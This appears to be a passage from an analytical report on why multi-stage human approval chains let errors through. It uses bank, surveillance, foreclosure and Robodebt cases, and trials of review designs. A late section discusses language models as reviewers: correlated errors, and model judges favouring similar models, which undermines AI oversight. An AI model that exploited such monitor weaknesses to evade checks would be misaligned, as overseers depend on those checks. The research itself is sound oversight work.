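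The two courts disagreed about how much outsiders should trust a bank's controls. *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (Hill, 2022) reports that Furman thought it would have been "borderline irrational" for the lenders to believe that such a sophisticated bank had sent so much money by mistake. The appeals judges pointed to warning signs. Revlon was in financial trouble, nobody had announced an early repayment, and Revlon could have bought back its debt far more cheaply on the open market. The judges held that a prudent investor would at least have telephoned Citibank. A legal reviewer who sees an odd case with two approvals has a similar choice between trusting the approvals and making a phone call, which usually takes little effort.

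### $81 trillion in place of $280

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion when it meant to send $280. *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) relays the Financial Times' account. A payments employee missed the error, and so did a second official who had to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next morning. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted. Citi reversed the payment several hours later.

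Citi did not confirm the amount. It said that a payment of this size could not have been executed and that other controls would have stopped any money leaving the bank. The Financial Times also reported that staff were working on a rarely used backup screen whose amount field already contained fifteen zeros, which the employee had failed to delete.

The amount in this case was nearly 300 billion times too large. Maker-checker should catch this kind of slip most easily, and the checker didn't need to understand an obscure setting to notice it. The checker may have approved by default, but the public accounts don't establish whether he or she was tired, hurried, confused by the screen or relying on the first employee. In *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, Lake (2025) interviewed an expert who suggested poor training, badly set alerts or complacency, which leaves most explanations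 open.

The third employee succeeded by looking at account balances, which no longer made sense, whereas the first two had looked at the payment. For a credit refusal, the nearest equivalent would be to check the software's output against a second source, such as the applicant's own documents.

### Surveillance applications that ten officials handled

The FBI needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court before it can search or wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. The judge hears only from the government, and the target rarely gets to challenge the order, so the application's accuracy depends heavily on the officials who prepare and approve it.

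The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes the approval chain. An FBI agent writes a request and must get approval from supervisors and lawyers in the field office, unit and section chiefs at headquarters, and lawyers in the FBI's general counsel's office. A Justice Department lawyer drafts the application, and a supervisor there usually reviews it. The FBI's director or deputy director certifies it, and the Attorney General or a senior deputy approves it. Roughly ten people are involved before a judge sees the application.

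Only two of them have to compare every factual statement with its source. Under the Woods Procedures, which the FBI introduced in 2001, the agent compiles a file with a supporting document for each statement. The agent and a supervisor then sign a form to confirm that they have checked every statement. Until July 2021, a manager at headquarters swore to the court that the application was true. This manager typically lacked detailed knowledge of the case and relied on that form.

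In December 2019, the Inspector General reported 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The applications overstated the reliability of an important source, Christopher Steele. The rules required that the agent who handled Steele approve the description of him, but nobody showed it to the agent, who said he would not have approved it. An FBI lawyer had altered an email about Page's relationship with another government agency, and later pleaded guilty. The senior officials who approved the applications couldn't have discovered either problem by reading the applications more carefully.

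The Inspector General then examined 29 other applications to find out whether the Page case was an anomaly. The FBI couldn't find the original files for four of them. By March 2020, auditors had found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25, an average of about 20 per application.

Many of these problems turned out to be gaps in the files rather than errors in the applications. After checking other records, the Justice Department told the court about 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. It considered four of them material, meaning capable of influencing the court's decision on probable cause:

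| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Material | 4 |
| Statement differed from its source | 93 |
| Wrong date | 42 |
| Typographical error | 38 |
| No supporting document found | 17 |
| Wrong source named | 15 |
| Total | 209 |

The auditors found another 209 statements (the equal totals are a coincidence) that lacked adequate support in the file, though the FBI later located that support elsewhere.

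The reassessment makes the findings less alarming. One typographical error was quoting someone as writing "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready", a difference that would not matter to a judge. The Department also concluded that none of the 209 errors affected whether there was probable cause.

But the Department division that decided which errors were material also employs the lawyers who draft the applications, and the Inspector General did not make its own judgement. One error that the Department classed as non-material was a statement that the target had returned from a country of counterintelligence concern, when he or she had been on a different continent. The four material errors affected three applications, about a tenth of the sample. One of these applications reported that the target had expressed support for an organisation but left out that the remarks were meant to provoke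 the police.

The audit was also unlikely to uncover the most serious kind of mistake, the omission of relevant facts, because auditors checked only whether documents supported what an application contained. Such omissions were central to the Page case, where the Justice Department conceded in January 2020 that at least the last two of the four applications had lacked probable cause.

Missing information explains most of the later approvals, because officials who read only the application can't tell whether it matches the file. The supervisors don't have that excuse, because they had the files. The Inspector General found little evidence in the files of how thoroughly supervisors had checked them, and blamed a lack of emphasis on supervisory review. Workload may have contributed at the start of the chain, since agents compiled the files by hand while running their investigations.

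A legal department that reviews automated decisions from a summary is in the same position as the Justice Department's senior officials. It may reject a summary that is illogical or doesn't meet the legal test, but it can't tell when a coherent summary is false.

### Foreclosure affidavits at one a minute

Overload is the main explanation for "robo-signing" in the American mortgage industry. In many states, a company foreclosing on a home through the courts has to file an affidavit about the debt, signed by someone with personal knowledge of the facts. After the housing crash, the companies that administer mortgages (servicers) needed huge numbers of these documents. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. Even if he spent 160 hours a month on nothing else, he had less than a minute for each.

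Three federal banking regulators examined 14 servicers in late 2010 and published their findings in April 2011. They found that employees had signed affidavits without personal knowledge of the facts, and that notaries had certified signatures without seeing anyone sign. They also criticised the servicers for having too few trained staff and for supervising their outside law firms poorly.

A notary confirms who signed a document, not whether the debt is correct. Even a scrupulous notary would therefore have let a wrong amount through, although the stamp looked like a second check.

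The outcomes were better than the process. The regulators reviewed about 2,800 foreclosure files and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and that servicers generally had the documents to prove their right to foreclose. A small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was bankrupt or had qualified for a trial change in the loan's terms. The regulators warned that they had reviewed too few files to estimate the number of such cases, and ordered the servicers to hire independent firms to look for more.

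As with Cigna's 1.2-second refusals, the pace alone shows that the signatures added no scrutiny, even where the result was right. Blaming overload understates the servicers' responsibility, because they chose how many people to employ. The signers were making sworn statements and risked prosecution for perjury, but that threat evidently did little to make them read the files. This is a reason to doubt that personal liability is enough to prevent approval by default when reviewers have no time to check.

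### Objections to Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system would calculate that she had claimed too much while unemployed. The law required officials to assess what she actually earned in each fortnight.

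The important approvals here were of the system rather than individual debts. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, developed the proposal. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the legislation behind it.

Officials noticed the legal problem before the scheme started. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes a Social Services official who wrote that month that the department would not support the proposal, for the same reason. In January 2015, another Social Services manager said that using the data this way would require a change in the law, and an acting group manager emailed Human Services to say that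 Social Services did not support the plan. A director at Human Services shared a colleague's reservations but felt time pressure to push the proposal forward.

A brief to the Human Services minister in January 2015 still identified a possible need for new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not. The Royal Commission found that the legal position had been reversed without explanation.

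According to LSJ, the inquiry found no evidence that Social Services had given Human Services the legal advice itself at the time. So Human Services knew that Social Services objected but apparently hadn't read the legal reasoning. The Cabinet ministers who approved the proposal knew even less, because the officials who prepared it had suppressed the objection.

In September 2017, when the scheme's lawfulness was in question, the legal team at Social Services sought advice to justify averaging (Neilson, 2023, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*). Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, found that the legal teams in both departments were "compromised". During the hearings she called the department's legal argument "really unconvincing". A witness conceded that it would have been prudent to get outside advice (InDaily, 2023, *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame,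 unconvincing’*).

In 2018, Social Services got outside advice from the law firm Clayton Utz, which concluded in a draft that averaging was unlawful. The department never had the draft finalised. People who rely on a lawyer's approval need to know whether she tested a scheme's legality or only looked for arguments in its favour. The 2017 lawyers may have thought they were making the best case for a client, and officials can disagree honestly about what a statute means.

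Checks outside the two departments also failed to stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points to several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. The tribunal doesn't publish its first-level decisions, and Human Services didn't file the appeals that would have led to a public ruling. Each decision therefore helped one person without changing the system.

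The Robodebt scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The Australian Government's response to the inquiry lists 220,439 reviews of people's benefits before 2017 and 928,751 in the scheme's later phases, so about four fifths of the reviews took place after the criticism had become widespread.

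Of these cases, Robodebt most closely resembles legal approval of an automated system in a company. Like the lawyers in Robodebt, in-house lawyers work for an organisation that wants the project to go ahead, and they receive questions that someone else has worded. A log of final approvals would not show whether a lawyer had objected to an earlier draft.

### Criticism of the three-lines model

An objection is more likely to survive if the person making it has the standing to insist on it. In banks, the three-lines model is supposed to give risk and compliance staff that standing by separating them from the business units they challenge.

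The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up in 2012 after banks manipulated the Libor interest rate, concluded in June 2013 that the "three lines of defence" model had often failed. In its final report, *Changing Banking for Good*, the commission said that the three lines had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that banks had blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability, and that risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who earned the money. In much of the system, people followed processes without exercising judgement.

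The commission had given an example two months earlier in its report on HBOS, a bank that needed a government-backed rescue in 2008 after heavy lending losses. The commission found that the bank's central risk department had been weak by design and that its divisions had been largely responsible for controlling their own risks.

Defenders of the model, including professional bodies for internal auditors, reply that banks applied it badly. They argue that if a bank gives its risk officers no authority, the fault lies with its management rather than with the idea of separating risk-taking from control. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, kept the three lines in its 2015 principles on corporate governance. In 2020, the Institute of Internal Auditors revised the model, dropped "defence" from its name and put more emphasis on cooperation between the lines.

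The defenders are right that low status can weaken any system of control, since a bank could ignore a single risk department just as easily. But their reply works less well against the complaint about accountability. The business unit may rely on risk and compliance to catch its mistakes, while risk and compliance assume the business unit has managed its own risks. In that case the structure is at fault as well as the management, because having several lines allows each to rely on another.

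The evidence can't settle the argument because many large banks used some version of the three lines before the financial crisis, including banks that came through it relatively well. The model's presence at a failed bank therefore doesn't show that it caused the failure. A fair test would compare similar banks with and without the model, and the commission had no such comparison.

A 2015 paper from the Financial Stability Institute proposed treating external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line of defence. These outsiders might notice beliefs that everyone inside a bank shares, but they would also give the first three lines another party to rely on.

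### Why failures don't give a failure rate

Courts and inquiries investigate chains that let a serious error through, so in these cases every reviewer has signed by definition, however good the chain normally is. Suppose three independent reviewers each catch 90% of errors. Out of 10,000 errors, about 10 will get past all three. An inquiry into any of those 10 will find three signatures and probably a plausible reason for each, but it would also find three signatures if the reviewers never checked anything.

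The same selection affects what seems to reveal errors:

| Case | Main reason the chain approved it | How the error came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Citibank and Revlon | Shared false belief | Review of the previous day's transactions |
| Citigroup's $81 trillion | Not publicly established | Account balances |
| Surveillance applications | Missing information | Auditors compared statements with the files |
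| Foreclosure affidavits | Overload | Borrowers' lawyers questioned the signers |
| Robodebt | Suppressed objection | Legal challenges by people with debts |

The cases show that checks of a different kind can catch what approvers miss. They can't show how often approvers catch errors first, because there is usually no court case or inquiry when a later approver stops an error. They therefore don't establish that later approvers are useless, or that only outsiders or a different source of evidence can find mistakes.

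The case reports also do not show which cause is most common. An inquiry can find emails about suppressed objections, but it will find no record of a reviewer's attention wandering for ten seconds. Investigators also put far more work into errors that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or harm hundreds of thousands of people than into a single wrong refusal of an £8,000 loan.

The audit of 29 surveillance applications comes closest to giving a failure rate, because the Inspector General didn't select them for known errors. 27 had errors, but that rate can't be projected onto the rest of the 3,399 applications over five years, because auditors chose the sample by judgement rather than at random. The court had approved all 29. The audit doesn't cover mistakes that a supervisor or lawyer corrected in a draft, and an estimate of the share of errors the chain catches would have to include them.

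Near-miss counts have a similar problem. Citigroup had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before, according to an internal report that Lake cites from the Financial Times. That drop could easily be chance. To measure how well its checkers performed in either year, Citigroup would also have to count the errors of that size that they stopped before the payments posted.

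## Trials of changes to the review process

Case reports can't show whether a different process would have caught the mistake. Finding out requires running the old and new processes on comparable cases and counting the errors each misses. Some of the best trials come from breast screening, because programmes already use two reviewers and many missed cancers are discovered within a couple of years.

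### Letting software decide who needs a second reader

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second radiologist. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score and helped the radiologists detect cancers. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

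The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
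| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found a larger share of the cancers. The trial's target was to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. It narrowly met that target, with a 95% confidence interval running from 35% fewer to 18% more.

The trial removed the second radiologist and also gave the remaining one the AI's help in finding cancers. That help may have more than made up for the loss, so the result doesn't show that the second radiologist was useless. A third group with the same triage but without that help would have separated the two effects.

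*Performance across different versions* also shows a weakness in this kind of triage. In Norwegian screening data, the version of the AI that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A second reader would therefore have seen most of the cancers that radiologists already catch, but fewer than half of those they don't catch. Some interval cancers weren't visible at screening, so no score could have flagged them. But a newer version of the AI gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, while the share for interval cancers was almost unchanged at 44.5%.

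Two other studies varied the AI's role:

- *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two triage rules. One would have cut the workload by 44% and missed one cancer that routine double reading found. The other would have cut it by 37% and missed none. A single cancer is too little evidence to choose between them.
- *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* replaced the second reader entirely, using old mammograms from 50,000 women in the UK. Twenty-two readers settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. The final results were no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of 5%. The arbitrators correctly overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who later turned out to have cancer.

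The arbitrators' mistakes matter because a review chain can let through an error that a second check found, if the person making the final decision has no good way to tell a real finding from a false alarm.

A lender that wanted to copy MASAI would need a score that predicts which of its decisions are wrong. Developers can train mammography software on images from women with confirmed cancer, but a lender has very few confirmed wrong refusals to train on, because most people it wrongly refuses go elsewhere. Even in mammography, the evidence for higher detection comes from one randomised trial of one AI system in one country, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

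### Deciding disability claims without a doctor's signature

The United States ran a much longer test of removing a reviewer, but it yielded much less. When somebody claims disability benefits from the Social Security Administration (SSA), an examiner at a state agency gathers the medical evidence and proposes a decision. A medical consultant, usually a doctor or psychologist, normally has to sign it. Starting in 1999, examiners at 20 sites could decide many claims alone, although children's claims and denials involving a mental impairment still needed the consultant's signature.

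Decisions came faster at the pilot sites. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Single Decisionmaker Model* (2013) compared 3,900 claims from 2011. Claims for back disorders took 26 days less at the pilot sites than elsewhere, where the average was 100 days. Claims for kidney, urinary and similar disorders took 11 days less. The auditors didn't adjust for differences in the claimants' age, education or other conditions. A statistical study by the SSA's own quality office, which adjusted for more factors, estimated that extending the pilot nationwide would save about 11 days per claim.

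It is much less clear whether examiners made more mistakes when they decided alone. According to the Social Security Advisory Board's *The Single Decision Maker Pilot* (2015), the quality office found fewer errors in those claims. But each site chose which claims to handle this way, and examiners presumably sent the difficult ones to a doctor. Some examiners also discussed cases with a doctor without recording it, so some decisions counted as theirs alone may have had a second reviewer.

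The SSA's measure of accuracy was also generous, because the quality office counted an error only if its reviewer disagreed with the decision and the disagreement changed the outcome. By that standard, accuracy in the state agencies was between 93.7% and 99.6% from 2007 to 2014. The office reported similarly high accuracy for judges who heard appeals, while another SSA body that reviewed the judges' favourable decisions was correcting or sending back 20–25% of them.

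The quality office estimated that using the pilot nationally would raise the approval rate for disability insurance by just under one percentage point, or about 14,000 claims. The SSA's actuaries calculated that phasing out the pilot would save about $3.7 billion in benefits between 2015 and 2023. That is a real saving only if the additional claimants weren't disabled, and nobody had collected the data to tell. If they were disabled, approval without the signature had spared them a wrongful refusal or a long appeal.

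After 16 years, the Advisory Board said it couldn't recommend whether to extend the pilot, change it or end it. Congress passed a law in 2015 requiring the Social Security Administration (SSA) to end it anyway, and examiners stopped deciding alone on 1 October 2018, according to the SSA's *Modifications to the Disability Determination Procedures; End of the Single Decisionmaker Test* (2018).

From November 2010, a narrower version let examiners nationwide approve certain claims without a doctor if software had flagged them as very likely to be valid. This is close to the MASAI design. Processing time fell by about three days, or 23%, and the quality office found no significant difference in accuracy, though its sample was small.

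The SSA returned to the idea in January 2025, when it had a backlog of more than 1.12 million claims and too few doctors. Under its *Temporary Instructions*, which run until January 2027, examiners with at least a year's experience can approve adult claims alone if a physical impairment fully justifies the award. A refusal still needs a doctor. The second signature therefore protects claimants from wrongful refusals, while the agency accepts a higher risk of paying somebody who isn't eligible. Ortis (2026), in *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program*, counts more than 150,000 expedited cases but doesn't report how many were decided correctly. The same omission made the first pilot impossible to judge.

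### Adding a reviewer who can find out more

Until 2002, Swiss officials decided disability claims mostly on the word of the applicant's own doctor. Eleven of the 26 cantons then began to have independent doctors review every claim, and the rest followed in 2005. *Does external medical review reduce disability insurance inflow?* (Liebert, 2019) compares the early cantons with similar areas in the later ones and estimates that the reviews cut new disability awards by 23%.

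The number of medical posts rose from 105 to 235, and the doctors gained the right to examine applicants in person and order further tests, so the change involved much more than an extra sign-off. In 2006, each doctor handled about 612 files, or roughly three per working day. The reduction came from conditions that are hard to diagnose, such as back pain and mental illness, where a second opinion is most useful.

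A drop in awards doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, because a strict reviewer can reject disabled people as well as healthy ones. Liebert found that more people worked after the change, which suggests that at least some of the refusals were right. He needs further assumptions to treat the drop as a minimum estimate of the wrong awards that the reviews prevented.

The Swiss and American results are hard to compare because neither study measured a catch rate. Still, it's plausible that the Swiss reviewers had a large effect because they could get new evidence. A lender's legal reviewer who gets three files a day and can phone the applicant would be in a similar position. One who gets 90 files a day and a summary of each is closer to the American doctor, who typically signed off a file compiled by somebody else.

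### Reversing the order of the queue

If reviewers tire as they work through a queue, two reviewers who take the cases in the same order will both be tired for the later ones. Reversing the order for one of them should help, because at least one reviewer would then see each case in the first half of their queue.

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in 46 English breast-screening centres, covering 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. Software randomly assigned each batch of mammograms, typically about 35, for its two readers to view in the same order or in opposite orders.

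Reversing the order made no difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they read in the same order, and they disagreed with each other about equally often. The change cost almost nothing, though some readers complained that they also had to reverse the paperwork.

The likely explanation is that there was no loss of vigilance to correct. A reader was about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case as in the first. The share of women each reader wanted to recall for more tests fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% by the 40th case, as readers got better at not recalling healthy women.

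A manager who saw only the recall rate would probably have blamed fatigue. Similarly, a reviewer who has settled into the work might override fewer decisions late in the morning, and a manager reading the sign-off log could mistake this for carelessness.

The trial doesn't show that long queues are harmless, because a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes and the median reader did two batches a day. The readers were also trained specialists whose employers regularly audited what they had missed. A compliance officer who reviews 200 cases in a day and has never had such an audit might well do worse at the end of the day than at the beginning.

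Reversing the order also made no difference in the 16 centres where second readers couldn't look up the first reader's decision, so access to that decision doesn't seem to explain the lack of effect overall.

### Planting known errors

Airports routinely plant errors. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was artificial if she flagged it, or that she missed one if she cleared the bag. The airport can use the results to calculate a catch rate for each screener.

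The figure covers only the kinds of threat in the image library. Hofer and Schwaninger, who studied the use of these data to assess individual screeners, recommended in 2005 that airports use a large, representative library and combine results over time, because a single screener sees too few planted images for a reliable score. Screeners can also learn to recognise the pictures in a small library.

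It is less clear whether planted threats improve the detection of real ones, because there seems to be no published trial that randomly assigned airports or screeners to work with or without them. In a 2007 laboratory follow-up to their experiment on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. This supports the use of planted threats, but the participants knew when they were practising.

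Tests with undercover agents also suggest that screeners miss less when they are tested often. USA Today reported in 2007 that screeners had missed about 75% of fake bombs at Los Angeles airport and 60% at Chicago O'Hare, but only about 20% at San Francisco, where screeners were tested constantly. But San Francisco's screeners also worked for a private contractor, and they may have learned to recognize the tests.

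Planted errors could help by making errors seem more common. The reviewer in the earlier model should catch 23% of errors when 0.1% of decisions are wrong and 66% when 1% are wrong. If the lender plants enough errors to raise the share from 0.1% to 1%, and the reviewer treats them as real, she will move to the stricter threshold and catch about four more of the 10 real errors in every 10,000 decisions.

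She would also reject about 520 more sound decisions, or 120 for each additional real error she caught. By its own values, the lender would accept only 30. Planting errors is therefore most useful where reviewers have become too lenient, and it could make a well-calibrated reviewer worse.

As a way to measure the catch rate, planting is on firmer ground. The number of errors it takes follows from the usual formula for a proportion. If a reviewer catches a share p of n planted errors, the 95% margin of error is about

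1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a catch rate of 70% and a margin of error of ten percentage points, the required sample size is 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1², or about 81.

| Aim | Planted errors |
|---|---|
| Estimate a 70% catch rate to within 10 points | 81 |
| Estimate it to within 5 points | 323 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% | about 290 before the change and 290 after |

If planted errors make up 1% of a reviewer's cases, she has to review 8,100 cases to see 81 planted errors, which takes about 90 working days at 90 cases a day. Reviewing the planted cases would take her only about seven hours at five minutes each, so most of the work is preparing believable files and making sure that no planted decision reaches a customer.

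Measuring a chain takes more planted errors than measuring a single reviewer. If three independent reviewers each catch 70% of the errors they see, only 9% of those planted at the start reach the third, so the lender would have to plant 900 for her to see 81. It could instead insert errors at the third stage with two false approvals attached. Comparing how often she catches these with how often she catches errors that carry no earlier approvals would show how much she relies on her colleagues. The planted errors also have to vary in kind. If all 81 were missing signatures, the lender would not learn how often she notices a debt that belongs to someone else.

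### Sending reviewers only some of the cases

When there are more cases than reviewers can handle, an organisation has to choose which ones they see. Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, developed a method for fraud alerts. It works in four steps:

1. A model learns from past cases to estimate how likely each new alert is to be fraud.
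2. A second model learns from past reviews how likely each analyst is to get a particular kind of case wrong. It needs only one analyst's verdict per past case.
3. For each alert, the system calculates the expected cost of leaving it to the software and of giving it to each analyst. Missing a fraud can cost more than blocking an honest customer.
4. The system looks at a whole batch of alerts together and finds the assignment with the lowest total cost that gives no analyst more work than they can do.

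The last step matters because the best analyst for a case may be even more useful on a different one. If Anna is slightly better than Ben on ordinary alerts but far better on forged documents, the system will keep her limited time for the forgeries.

Across a range of scenarios, the method cut the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler ways of assigning cases. The nine analysts were simulated, so they didn't get bored, learn that the system sent them only suspicious cases, or start to trust it. The 8.4% also excludes the cost of building the system and collecting enough past verdicts from each analyst.

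In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) describe a newer method that also works when most experts have judged only some of the past cases. It lets the organisation set the share of work that goes to each expert and to the software. Like Alves and colleagues, they tested which assignments give accurate results on existing data, but not how working under such a system for months affects reviewers.

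Both methods improve on sending cases at random, but a reviewer can't correct errors in cases she is never sent. Suppose 100 of 10,000 refusals are wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 1,000 and catches 70% of the errors she sees. With random selection, she sees about 10 errors and catches 7. If a risk score puts 60 of the errors into her 1,000 cases, she catches 42, misses 18 and never sees the other 40.

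Adding more reviewers hardly helps at that point. Three independent reviewers reading the same 1,000 cases would catch about 58 errors and could catch at most 60. It may be better to have the second and third reviewers read other cases.

If the software escalates cases close to its cut-off, the errors that stay hidden are also likely to be those with scores far from it. The refusal in the loan example might seem too clear to need human review, because the score was well below the cut-off.

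The system won't learn from these errors either, because it gets human verdicts only on the cases it escalates. The obvious remedy is to review a random sample of the other cases, but the sample has to be large. If there are 40 errors among the 9,000 unreviewed cases, a sample of 300 has about a one-in-four chance of containing none. A sample of 300 with no errors would be compatible with as many as 90 errors in the 9,000.

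### Replacing a reviewer with a language model

A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can read a case file in seconds and does not get tired, so an organisation might use one as its second or third reviewer, or build a chain from several. The benefit depends on how often the models miss the same errors.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or a similar design made more similar errors. More accurate models also tended to make the same errors, even when they came from different developers.

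The 60% figure measures how often models agree when both are wrong, not how often they are wrong on the same case. When a reviewer can only approve or reject, two models that are both wrong on a case have always made the same mistake. To measure the dependence between reviewers, a lender would need to know how often the second model misses an error that the first has missed.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved, even after adjusting for the fact that accurate models agree more often because both are usually right. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A language model may therefore be a poor choice to review refusals recommended by a similar model.

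Dependence between reviewers increases the number of wrong decisions that pass by a larger factor when each reviewer is good. If three models each miss 10% of wrong decisions independently, 10 of every 10,000 wrong decisions will pass all three. With high dependence, as Swain and Guttmann defined it, each later model has a 55% chance of missing a wrong decision that the previous model missed, and about 300 will pass. The real level of dependence could be higher or lower, and it probably varies with the task.

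The models in both studies are now at least a year old. Newer models are more accurate, so they may miss fewer errors, but more of the errors they still miss may be the same ones. Pairing a model with a human reviewer doesn't fully solve this, since Anthropic's testers and its automated check tended to miss the same dangerous commands.

Models have the clear advantage of being quicker to test than human reviewers. A lender can run 10,000 planted errors through three models overnight and count how many all three miss, while a single estimate for human reviewers takes months. The lender can then try a different model, different instructions or access to the original records, and repeat the test.

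### Common advice with little evidence behind it

Laboratory studies have tested blind checks, individual feedback and having reviewers form a view before seeing the AI's answer, with mixed results for the last. Several other popular measures have hardly been tested. No published trial appears to have measured how many more wrong decisions reviewers catch at sign-off when an organisation introduces any of the following.

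The closest evidence on mandatory written reasons comes from psychology experiments on accountability. Lerner and Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that having to justify a decision makes people think harder mainly when they know about it beforehand and don't know what their audience wants to hear. A legal reviewer who sees two approvals can probably guess what her audience wants to hear, and she can also paste in a standard sentence as her reason. If writing a reason takes two minutes, 1,000 refusals a day adds about 33 hours of work a day to each stage.

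A minimum review time would rule out sign-offs as fast as Cigna's, but the circuit-board experiment suggests that it can't make reviewers pay attention. Raising the average review time for the same 1,000 refusals from two minutes to five would add 50 hours of work a day at each stage.

**One named accountable person.** In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students who knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer of the errors that come from trusting automation. But they worked alone and expected to explain themselves soon afterwards to a researcher who knew the right answers. A named executive may hear about a wrong refusal years later, or never. Personal liability did little to make the signers of foreclosure affidavits read their files. Naming one person could also make others in the chain less careful, since they would know who would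 take the blame.

Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and adding pauses when people oversee AI agents. The mammography trial gives some reason to doubt that rotation is worthwhile within the first half hour, at least for specialists. Nobody seems to have tested rotation over a full day of approvals.

None of these would be especially hard to test. A lender could require written reasons for a random half of its cases, plant 290 errors in each half and compare the catch rates. If reviewers saw 1,000 refusals a day and 1% of them were planted errors, the trial would take about three months.
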